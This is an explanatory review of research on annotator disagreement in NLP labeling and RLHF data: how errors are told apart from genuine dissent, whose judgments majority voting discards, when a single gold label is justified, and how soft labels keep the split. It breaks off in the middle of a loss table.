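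At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Their 7,732 judgments included verdicts on their own explanations. A label counts as an error only if everyone who chose it rejects all the explanations they gave for it, no matter how unpopular the label is.

In one item, the text said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents each, and the claim was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the claim as following from the text, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation, so the label looks like a slip. Another marked a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, and later withdrew the label, although two of the other three accepted it. Both labels are errors under the rule, but the second annotator may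 have changed their mind, perhaps prompted by the other explanations on the screen.

The annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and withdrew 129 of them, or 14.7%. The other 749 labels averaged 1.5 per item, so a good deal of variation remained after annotators withdrew their mistakes. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50. These figures don't give a general error rate, because the researchers chose the items from a collection known for disagreement.

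A stricter version of the test keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. Alpha then reaches 0.69, but the test is again a majority vote. For the label "neither" alone, annotators still defended 92 of their own explanations that the others rejected.

The study also tested how well rarity identifies mistakes. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 crowdworkers for each of the same items, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of those crowdworkers had chosen them. The annotators themselves later judged 35 of the 100 rarest labels to be errors. Picking at random would have found about 15, so rarity does help identify errors. Still, for almost two-thirds of the rarest labels, an annotator who had chosen the label defended it on reflection. Counting approvals from the other three annotators worked better, finding 47 errors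 in its top 100. GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, found 46.

Self-approval is an imperfect test. People may stand by a bad label out of stubbornness, and they may well recognize their own explanation even without a name on it. They may also give up a reasonable label because someone else's explanation sounds more expert. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried the method on judgments about what sentences mean, not on questions of value. If it were used on those, a strict annotator who found the joke hateful would presumably approve that reason a month later, and the method would keep the label.

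### Letting annotators argue

Another way to use reasons is to let annotators exchange them and see which disagreements remain. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 crowdworkers for two tasks. In one, workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. In the other, they applied written definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The researchers formed groups of three with one dissenter each. Members argued in a text chat over two rounds, then each gave a final answer of either label or "irresolvable" without seeing the others' answers. The analysis covers 308 groups, a third of which had only two active members with opposing views.

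A dispute counted as resolved only if everyone ended on the same label. Members were less likely to resolve a dispute when they blamed it on personal taste, a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence in the text. In the study's statistical model, the odds of resolution were almost 90% lower when all members blamed personal taste than when none did, and about three-quarters lower for each of the other two causes.

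This fits the idea that argument settles misunderstandings more easily than differences in standards. But members named the causes after the discussion, and some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to persuade anyone. Their diagnoses were also not very stable. In the task about people and places, 49% of workers expected missing context to cause disagreement before they talked, and 24% still blamed it afterward. The type of task made little difference, as disputes over sarcasm were slightly easier to resolve than those with a written definition, but not significantly so in statistical terms.

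Discussion did correct mistakes. The researchers had correct answers for 25 of the sentences about people and places, and workers who discussed their disagreements became more accurate on these. Two small comparison groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, one after seeing others' answers, and neither was detectably more accurate than workers were on their first attempts. Workers evidently repeat some mistakes when they reconsider their labels, and correct them only after hearing someone else's argument. Anyone who only repeated the questions would mistake those errors for settled views.

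Agreement after a discussion may also be deference. In groups that began two against one, the majority's label prevailed about half the time, which Schaekermann and colleagues take as evidence against groupthink. But the other cases include disputes that were never resolved, so they don't show that minorities often won. Workers also had money at stake, since they earned $1 for each stage of the study and could earn another 50 cents for each dispute in which the whole group chose the correct answer. Groups in which one member did most of the writing agreed more often, as one would expect if the others were giving in. Yet when these groups agreed on a sentence with a known answer, they were also more likely to be right.

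### Answers with no opinion behind them

People can also give an answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is a serious problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of chatbot training that uses a reward model. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Respondents may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. If annotators also answer without an opinion, keeping every one of those labels does not preserve a minority view.

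The paper distinguishes four kinds of response. Non-attitudes have no preference behind them. Constructed preferences are judgments that people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Measurement artifacts come from problems such as confusion about the task. Genuine preferences reflect what annotators value, and the paper would use methods that represent several viewpoints only for these.

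In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful it would be to fulfill a request, one person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

It is less clear how common such reversals are. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired scores differed by more than 30 points, while 71% differed by 15 or less. For PRISM, the main text reports that people gave inconsistent scores to 20% of similar pairs, but an appendix reports 55% for the same thresholds, based on a far larger pool of pairs.

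The researchers also examined 44 cases in which the same person gave the same exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these, or 57%, as non-attitudes, a share that applies only to ratings already known to be inconsistent. All 25 concerned factual questions or generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values. The researchers classified three as constructed preferences and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. They also considered the type of content when classifying each case, so their method partly produced this pattern. The evidence for non-attitudes is therefore weakest for the value judgments that matter most here.

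Value judgments can be quite stable. The Arabic study found this for sexism, although its annotators had detailed guidelines and only two labels to choose from. An unstable answer can still reflect a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

Their evidence on consequences depends on a debatable measure. They calculated how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more variable half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering them out changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But requests on one theme can differ in seriousness, so someone who judges each request by its details may look less consistent than someone who rates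 every request about self-harm as very harmful. The filter could remove lenient annotators with settled views, much as the 85% cutoff in the earlier example removed strict ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They also argue that averaging over many annotators would not cancel it, because the inconsistent annotators lean toward lenient ratings, though this argument relies on the debatable measure. They doubt that better statistical models could absorb the noise, because an empty response and one that depends on wording need different treatment, not just different amounts of discounting. They leave open how widespread the problem is and whether filtering would improve reward models.

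None of this favors majority voting, since empty answers are no more meaningful when most annotators give them. It does support checking whether answers are stable before counting or preserving them. By the paper's estimate, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. That check would still miss annotators who understand a criterion differently but apply it consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can give consistent answers every time, and researchers can learn why they disagree only by asking them what they meant.

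## Whose judgments disappear when labels are combined?

Even a stable, carefully considered judgment disappears from the gold labels if it is outvoted. If all annotators were outvoted about equally often, the majority label could still fairly summarize the whole pool's judgments. Researchers have checked whether some annotators or demographic groups are outvoted more often than others.

### How unevenly annotators lose

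In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority label in three datasets that had kept individual labels. In the first, 18 people labeled 27,665 posts for hate speech. In the second, 1,481 people labeled 14,071 texts for sentiment, and in the third, 82 people labeled 58,011 texts for emotion. The emotion data supplied six yes-or-no tasks (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise), for a total of eight tasks.

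If the majority represented everyone about equally, annotators' kappas with the majority label would cluster around one value. They roughly did for joy, but 27 of the 82 annotators for disgust had a kappa below 0.3, as did more than 450 of the 1,481 for sentiment. On many tasks, a substantial share of annotators scored between 0 and 0.4. Even these scores overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote helped decide the majority label, and the datasets average only three or four labels per item.

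Some of the low scores have ordinary causes. The sentiment annotators labeled only about 40 texts each, so chance alone can easily shift a kappa by 0.1 in either direction. Kappa also tends to be low for rare labels, and disgust is probably rare. Some annotators were presumably careless or misunderstood the task, as Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge.

The Arabic sexism study by Bazaid and Zubiaga is more informative here because its annotators did well on checks of attention and consistency. Each comment had three annotators, so every split comment lost one vote. The lost vote was "sexist" on 16.1% of the comments and "not sexist" on 18.1%. Overall, majority voting discarded strict and lenient judgments in similar numbers.

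The outvoted labels were less evenly split in the Moroccan group, where two annotators were much stricter than the third. The outvoted label was "not sexist" on 21.2% of the group's 2,325 comments and "sexist" on 13.6%, as one would expect if the two stricter annotators often outvoted the lenient one. GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model the researchers prompted to do the same task, agreed with the stricter two on 83% to 85% of test comments and with the lenient one on 73%. A project that used the model to check its annotators would have rated the lenient one least reliable.

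Recruitment removed some judgments before any vote took place. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's first pilot, participants only had to live in the right country, and some gave labels that differed markedly from the rest. Bazaid and Zubiaga then also required annotators to have been born in the country and to hold its nationality. This rule suits a study of how a particular community judges sexism, but it excludes immigrants and citizens born abroad.

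The study can't show whether the three communities have different standards. By majority vote, 34.5% of the Egyptian comments were labeled sexist, compared with 42.7% of the Saudi and 49.2% of the Moroccan comments. But each group labeled only comments in its own dialect, so the Egyptian annotators may have been more lenient or the Egyptian comments milder. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have annotators judge comments from the other dialects, which would help separate these explanations.

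### Differences between groups

The sentiment dataset also recorded the annotators' race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators had 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The differences between men and women, and among moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38), were not significant.

The evidence for the racial difference may be weaker than it looks. The reported test implies about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, it overstated the significance. Prabhakaran and colleagues also left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators, including Middle Eastern annotators (two people) and non-binary annotators (one person). They had good statistical reasons, but as a result nobody measured how well the majority label reflected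 the judgments of the smallest groups.

Majority voting puts small groups at a disadvantage simply because of their size. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the pool and a project draws five annotators at random for each item. Nobody from the group will vote on 59% of items (0.9⁵), and its members will hold a majority of the votes on fewer than 1%. Their view will therefore rarely become the gold label unless enough other annotators share it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of older adults, who can have distinct views on aging, while most crowdworkers are younger.

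Losing a group's judgments matters most when the item is about that group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the people a statement demeans are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, because it affects them and they have relevant experience. Their model predicts which group a comment targets, then uses what annotators said about their backgrounds and experience of online content to predict how those from the targeted group would rate its offensiveness on a five-point scale. Its predictions of the group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model without the annotator information. It also predicted more accurately how much members of the group disagreed with each other.

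These results show that information about annotators helps predict the ratings given by targeted people. They don't show how often the majority overrules those people, or that group membership itself explains the improvement. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the model may partly have learned to recognize individuals. Race alone did not improve predictions of individual ratings over the text-only model, and neither did gender or age. The most useful single fact, whether an annotator considered toxic posts a problem, barely helped by itself.

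*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents data collected to compare groups of annotators. People had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe replies, and annotators judged its last reply in each conversation. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced pool, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question counted as a rating of "unsafe". The researchers aimed for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. After they removed 19 people for poor work, 104 remained: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine (Latino or Latina), 21 Asian and 13 multiracial annotators.

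Agreement within groups varied, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine annotators agreed with one another most on a standard reliability statistic, while White annotators agreed most when measured by how many chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic traits influence safety judgments more than others, and that disagreement was high throughout the pool.

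The quality filter also left the pool less balanced at analysis than it had been at recruitment. It removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the Latine annotators. The researchers screened for people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same rating, which are sensible grounds for removal.

The gap was larger between the annotators and the company's safety experts, who write the rules for such work. The expert label differed from the annotators' majority label on 34% of conversations. On 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe"; the reverse happened on 4%. Whether a project let the experts decide or took a vote, it would overrule either the experts or most of its annotators on about a third of the conversations.

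### Inferring what each group objected to

A vote of "unsafe" doesn't show what the annotator objected to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer annotators' objections from the DICES ratings. They had a language model record which features each conversation contained, such as a false claim presented as fact or a chatbot changing the subject. They then searched for simple combinations of features that predicted when a particular annotator would vote "unsafe".

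Some annotators misunderstood the task and reacted to what the user had written, even when the chatbot's reply was safe. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a case the instructions did not clearly address.

The researchers repeated the analysis for demographic groups, using the majority vote within each group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennials judged the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators called this unsafe, but those with a high school education or less called it safe. For most groups, the researchers found rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

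These rules show only part of what a vote discards. When the researchers compared each group with the overall majority, they counted only conversations that the group considered unsafe and the majority considered safe. Their analysis also appears to include the 19 annotators whom the DICES team had removed.

Small groups will also differ from the overall majority by chance. Suppose the groups don't actually differ, and 45% of people in each find a reply unsafe. A group of 13 would still have a majority for "unsafe" about 36% of the time, and a group of 49 about 24% of the time. Some of a small group's apparent disagreement with the overall majority may therefore be due to chance. Oesterling and colleagues say that their findings do not show that identity causes the differences and should not be used to predict what any individual will decide.

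### Group averages and individual annotators

In statistics, the ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. Suppose ten annotators, five from each of two groups, label the same 100 comments.

| | Comments each annotator calls hateful | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 |
| Group B | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 |

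Group B is clearly stricter on average. But of the 25 ways to pair an annotator from A with one from B, the annotator from A is stricter in six, and the two are equally strict in another four. If you guessed that an unknown annotator had called 35 comments hateful, you would be wrong by 13 on average. If you knew the annotator's group and guessed 30 for A or 40 for B, you would still be wrong by 12 on average. Almost nine-tenths of the variance in these counts lies within the groups.

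The racial difference in the sentiment data is also small compared with the variation within each group. Agreement with the majority label averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, with a standard deviation of more than 0.25 in each group. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black annotator would agree with the majority label more closely than a randomly chosen White annotator about 45% of the time.

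*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues took 111,780 labels from 5,002 people who judged whether online comments were toxic, and trained a model with a separate component for each person. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women, for example, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random groups.

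This is a demanding test, because the model had already been given other labels from the same people and may not have needed information about their group. The study also left out race. A later paper, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), addresses both problems. It covers 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including the DICES ratings and the same sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues had analyzed. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text plus age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an identification number.

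Demographics slightly improved the predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, but the identification number improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference. The small gain for familiar annotators came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so their demographics identified them as individuals, as an identification number would. This may also have happened in the study of targeted groups by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein.

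Neither result shows that groups have the same standards. The tests average over all kinds of comments, and a difference may appear mainly when a comment concerns the group itself. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which LGBTQ annotators found homophobic content more toxic than other annotators did. They expected group information to help more on data that matched comments to the groups they mention. It therefore makes sense to recruit annotators from an ethnic group to judge a joke about that group, but it is much less safe to assume how any one of them would vote.

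### A minority of people and a minority of votes

Losing a vote is also different from belonging to a minority group. Suppose 80 people from a large group and 20 from a small group judge the joke, and 30% of the large group and 60% of the small group find it hateful.

| | Hateful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (80 people) | 24 | 56 |
| Small group (20 people) | 12 | 8 |
| Everyone | 36 | 64 |

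The gold label is "acceptable", which overrules most of the small group. But two-thirds of the people who voted "hateful" belong to the large group, and eight members of the small group voted "acceptable".

To learn what the small group thinks, a project has to recruit more of its members and report their votes separately. This still leaves out the 24 people in the large group who also found the joke hateful. Balanced recruitment may not change the gold label either. With equal numbers from both groups, 45% would vote "hateful" and the label would still be "acceptable". Keeping each annotator's label preserves all 36 dissenting votes, but it can't show what the small group thinks if none of its members are in the pool.

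### Does the majority default to one perspective?

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) write in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, that majority voting typically defaults to a "Western, White, male perspective". They cite two works in support. One introduced jury learning and found that changing the make-up of a panel changes some of the verdicts, but this doesn't show which group an ordinary panel favors. The other examines design biases in datasets and models, so it bears on the claim more directly. Still, two works are little evidence for a claim about what typically happens.

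The direct measurements support some parts of the claim better than others. In the sentiment data, the majority label matched White annotators slightly better than Black annotators, but it did not match men significantly better than women. In the DICES data, where women outnumbered men, Oesterling and colleagues inferred rules for women that were relatively close to those of the overall majority. The rules for White, college-educated and Gen Z annotators, who were also the largest groups in their categories, were relatively close to the majority's too.

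All the annotators in that part of DICES lived in the United States, so their ratings can't show whether the majority view is a Western one. Munir and colleagues, however, found that most of the studies they reviewed rely on settings in the Global North. They also cite an estimate that about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable, so these people can't influence the majority label on those tasks.

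A majority label reflects the most common view among the people a project recruits and keeps. In many projects those people may well be mostly Western or White, but the gold labels in the Arabic study came entirely from Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan annotators. Each panel in that study had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on any comment. Even when most annotators are Western or White, we can't tell from the label whether they voted as they did for that reason. Munir and colleagues themselves criticize using age, gender and race as stand-ins for what people know and have experienced, so it is odd to describe the majority's view in those terms.

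## When is a single settled label the right aim?

A moderation system has to leave a post up or take it down, even if the people who labeled similar posts disagreed. Developers can therefore want one label per item without thinking that the dissenters were careless. The case for a single label is strongest when everyone must follow the same policy, when the question has a true answer, or when a model would do harm by learning one of the competing judgments.

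### Recording opinions or applying a policy

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of labeling that projects often mix. In descriptive labeling, annotators report their own beliefs, as they would in a survey. In prescriptive labeling, they apply one policy, set out in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content rules needs prescriptive ones.

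To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three equal groups, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their kappa was 0.20. The second group applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78. The third group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the first group, apparently because they had filled the gaps in the definition with their own views.

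Many projects resemble that last group. They ask a question that sounds like a matter of policy, give a brief definition, and treat the answers as if everyone had applied the same rule. Röttger and colleagues criticize this approach because the labels neither survey opinion properly nor encode a consistent policy. Scoring annotators against the gold label in these projects penalizes them for departing from a policy that nobody gave them.

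When a project has a real policy, the gold label "hateful" is shorthand for "breaks our rule on hate speech". The project can fairly correct an annotator who departs from that label, but the correction, like adjudication under the guidelines, is about the rule, not what is hateful.

Röttger and colleagues also point out that a prescriptive project can act on every disagreement, either by correcting an annotator or by clarifying the guideline. Because the policy is in writing, outsiders can read it and object to it, which they can't do with a majority vote that records no reasons. But even very long guidelines leave gaps where annotators have to use their own judgment. And if the people the policy affects most have no part in writing it, the project can exclude their views before labeling begins.

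### When the question has a true answer

A single correct label is worth having on factual questions, such as whether a medical claim is true. A dissenting label on such a question can be wrong. Finding the correct label is difficult, though, because a majority can vote for a false claim.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had instructed the chatbot to include a factual error in 140 of them. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers first checked the answers section by section. GPT-5 then checked the sections that contained factual claims. Every section on which the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 went to adjudication, along with a few others, for a total of 834. Medical experts judged these sections from their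 own knowledge, and fact-checkers separately looked for published evidence.

First-pass annotators caught only 21% of the errors on average, and GPT-5 caught 71%, measured against an answer key that included the experts' rulings. The 71% somewhat overstates GPT-5's performance because its own flags helped determine which sections the experts saw, but fresh runs of the same model still caught 67%. When an annotator flagged an error, the answer key confirmed it 87% of the time, but a colleague who had read the same section disagreed with the annotator roughly three-quarters of the time. A majority vote would therefore have discarded many correct flags, which is a good argument for adjudication and for keeping minority labels until an adjudicator has seen them.

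The 21% partly reflects a difference in instructions. The first-pass annotators did not have to check references, while the experts were told to count a citation of a nonexistent publication as a minor error. The experts also read the comments from whoever had flagged the section. Those who had found no error or felt unable to judge were then told to assume the comments were correct and judge again. The experts identified an error in about 65% of their judgments before seeing the comments, and in another 20% only afterward. Still, the first-pass annotators clearly missed important errors, since even without prompting, the experts identified an error that would hinder a patient's actions or understanding in 35% of their judgments.

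Adjudicators did not agree especially well either. Two experts independently judged 114 of the disputed sections:

| Verdicts of the two experts | Sections |
|---|---|
| Both found an error | 90 |
| Both found no error | 2 |
| One found an error and the other did not | 22 |

The experts agreed on 81% of the sections, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. Much of this gap arises because a section normally went to adjudication only if a person or a machine suspected an error, so errors were bound to be common there. The experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, or 83%, but this is not the chatbots' error rate. Even if all 692 belonged to the wider answer key of 1,730 sections, which includes the undisputed ones, they would make up only 40% of it.

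The same selection lowers alpha, much as a shortage of hateful posts does. Of the experts' 228 verdicts on the 114 sections, 202 were "error", so chance alone would produce disagreement on about 20.3% of sections. The experts actually disagreed on 19.3%:

α = 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 ≈ 0.05

Suppose the same experts had read 114 undisputed sections and agreed that every one was correct. They would still be split over the same 22 sections, but alpha would rise to about 0.80. That assumption is optimistic, because they might have found errors in those sections too. But the example shows that the 0.05 doesn't measure how well doctors agree about medical claims in general. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that they do not know how often adjudicators would agree on a random sample.

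The disagreement still matters because disputed sections are the ones that projects send to adjudicators, and in about one case in five, a second expert would have reversed the ruling. The experts gave 26 "no error" verdicts, and the other expert contradicted 22 of them, compared with only 22 of the 202 "error" verdicts. The fact-checkers disagreed more often, on 66 of the 203 sections that two of them judged, although their alpha works out slightly higher, at about 0.15.

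In one dispute, a chatbot had said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker found no mention of this on the websites of major hospitals and ruled that the chatbot had made it up. A medical expert ruled that these symptoms were a possible complication. A single label is still the proper aim here, because only one of them can be right and better evidence could show which. Until someone finds that evidence, a project might reasonably mark the item as unresolved.

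### Judgments that a model should not learn

Another argument for settling disputes is that some judgments should not influence a model at all, however many people hold them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reject both taking a majority vote over human preferences and faithfully reproducing their diversity. They cite an estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child can't be raised properly without physical punishment. In a survey of values, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable. A chatbot that matched local opinion would have to accommodate such views.

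They instead propose a minimum standard, or "floor". Developers should train AI to be competent, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, a chatbot may adapt to local conventions and to legitimate differences in values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation. Popular support cannot justify an answer that falls below the floor, whether a majority or a minority favors it. For example, annotators tend to reward answers that agree with them, but the floor would exclude a flattering falsehood even if most of them preferred it.

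Kazeev and Phan defend these standards by arguing that each can be checked against something other than opinion. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on results, honesty on whether the model's statements match its internal estimates, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They concede that choosing such standards is part of a tradition, but argue that the choice differs in kind from asking what a population prefers.

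The defense is convincing for accuracy, but it does not clearly exclude all of their own examples. They note that physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so requiring lawfulness won't rule out endorsing it there. They could appeal to evidence that it harms children, but in their account, which results count depends on the user's goal, and a parent may care most about obedience. To exclude the endorsement everywhere, they would need a further principle about children's rights, which none of the four standards supplies.

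Mushkani (2026) argues for pluralism in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, but accepts that developers need not accommodate views that deny other people equal standing, erase legally protected rights or enable targeted harm. Mushkani adds that whoever excludes a view should name it, explain why, record who made the decision, preserve the dissent where that is safe, and offer a way to appeal. Mushkani developed these conditions mainly from urban design projects in which people judged how safe or inclusive a street looked, and has not tested whether following them leads to better decisions.

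Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, would give groups a say in deciding when to use a single label if a decision materially affects their welfare, rights or responsibilities. They would apply firm limits on safety, legality and privacy before accommodating other differences. If a disagreement about values is stable, a system could then present several positions, adapt to the context or leave the choice to a participatory process.

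Both sides start from some commitments that are not up for a vote. Kazeev and Phan doubt that a fair procedure is enough, because majorities have often endorsed discrimination. Mushkani doesn't rely on procedure alone either, and requires the limits to respect rights whatever the participants decide. Like Mushkani, Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and the reasons for it, and to let affected communities challenge it. The two sides differ mainly over how much power people should have to contest the way developers turn such commitments into categories and labels.

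### A harassment rule and a drug dosage

Suppose a platform bans repeated, unwanted insults aimed at a private person. The argument from policy is strong here because users need to know in advance what they may post, and two people who send the same messages should get the same treatment. An annotator who thinks insults are a normal part of online life still has to apply the rule. The argument from fact covers only part of the case, because the number of messages is a fact but whether a remark was insulting is partly a judgment. Kazeev and Phan's floor would exclude help with intimidation, but probably not every message that is merely cruel.

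A platform might try to avoid such judgments by asking annotators only about the facts and letting a program apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this approach with made-up rules for clothing, school meals, pet dogs and forum comments. For each rule, some participants said whether an item had any of three prohibited features, while others saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each of the 2,000 items per rule received 20 answers of each kind. Although both methods should logically have found the same violations, participants on average found fewer when asked directly whether an item broke the rule.

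The gap between feature labels and direct judgments of violations was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for comments. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a statistically significant difference, which is no more than the test could produce by chance. That share rose to about 10% when the people who judged features also learned that the purpose was to decide whether comments were respectful. The effect may therefore be modest for a harassment rule. Still, a platform that wants a model to reproduce human judgments about violations should ask annotators about violations, because a model trained on feature labels will tend to find too many.

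A question about drug dosage should have a single settled label almost entirely because the answer is a matter of fact, and the minimum standard for accuracy supports the same conclusion. A dose that is dangerous for a child is dangerous no matter how many annotators prefer the reply that recommends it. If a company required its chatbot to refer all such questions to a pharmacist, the gold label would show whether an answer followed that policy, not whether the dose was right.

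Even a correct ruling on a number can hide a disagreement. One chatbot in Cecil and Freedman's study wrote that people with cystic fibrosis need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. A fact-checker and a medical expert both ruled that the section contained a major error. The fact-checker cited a hospital document, according to which many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more calories than others. The expert wrote that many children do need two to three times the usual intake, but accepted other criticisms of the section, such as those of its vitamin advice, with some reservations. A developer who kept only the label "error" could not tell which number the chatbot should have given.

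### A political joke and a recorded dissent

Facebook removed a comment showing a cartoon character choosing between two buttons. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), the user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it". The case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions.

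The argument from fact doesn't settle this case. The genocide is a historical fact, but the dispute was about whether the joke endorsed or mocked its denial. The majority of the Oversight Board decided that the meme exposed a contradiction in the Turkish government's position and fell under an exception for content that condemns hatred. The minority thought that the user's intention was not clear enough and that the comment contained a harmful generalization about Armenians. Kazeev and Phan's floor would stop a model from denying the genocide, but it doesn't specify how clearly a satirist must signal that a joke is satire. Only the need for a common policy justifies a single ruling here.

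The ruling was binding and Facebook had to restore the comment, but the Board also published the minority's reasons. The majority had noted that Facebook's satire exception did not appear in its public rules. Gizmodo reported that the company then agreed to add it, which let people who post political jokes read the rule that would decide their case.

An annotation project can similarly keep the gold label for enforcement and store the original labels beside it, along with the annotators' reasons, the adjudicator's reasons and the version of the policy that applied. If the policy changes, the project can find the affected items without starting again. It can also record which rule an annotator departed from, rather than only that they were wrong.

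A vote recorded without its reasons can be misleading. In one case, the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a post that contained a slur. The minority objected that removal was disproportionate and that Facebook should have considered other measures. If a dataset recorded only "remove" and "keep", the minority would appear to have found the slur acceptable.

Collecting reasons takes time, however. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) object to gold labels that appear to come from nobody. They asked 30 crowdworkers to judge how fair short texts were and to explain how their own background had shaped each judgment. The task had only two rounds of labeling but took 32 minutes on average, or almost £5 per person at £9 an hour. Some participants reconsidered their views as they reflected, so a project that asks for reasons should save the label people gave beforehand.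 Others were uncomfortable disclosing so much about themselves. It is cheaper to request reasons only where they are most useful, as Cecil and Freedman did by requiring a comment whenever a first-pass annotator found an error.

Stored dissent also has no effect unless someone uses it. A model trained only on the gold labels will behave as though nobody had dissented, even if the project stored the other votes. Mushkani distinguishes documenting a disagreement from giving dissenters any authority, such as a right to have a named person answer their objection. A developer could instead choose a different panel to make the rulings, but would have to justify that choice.

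## What do soft labels keep, and what do they lose?

A developer who has stored every vote can use the dissent in training. The simplest way is to use soft labels. For the joke that split five annotators three to two, the training target is then 0.6 "acceptable" and 0.4 "hateful" instead of just "acceptable".

### The training loss

Most classifiers already output a probability for each label, so they can learn from shares without a redesign. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from its target. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

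loss = −Σ p(k) × log q(k)

Here p(k) is the target for label k, q(k) is the probability that the model gives to that label, and the sum runs over all labels. With a single gold label, p is 1 for that label and 0 for the others. With a soft label, p is the share of annotators. If q is the model's probability for "acceptable", the loss for the joke is:

loss = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

| Model's probability for "acceptable" | Loss with gold label "acceptable" | Loss with soft label 0.6/0.4 |
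|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
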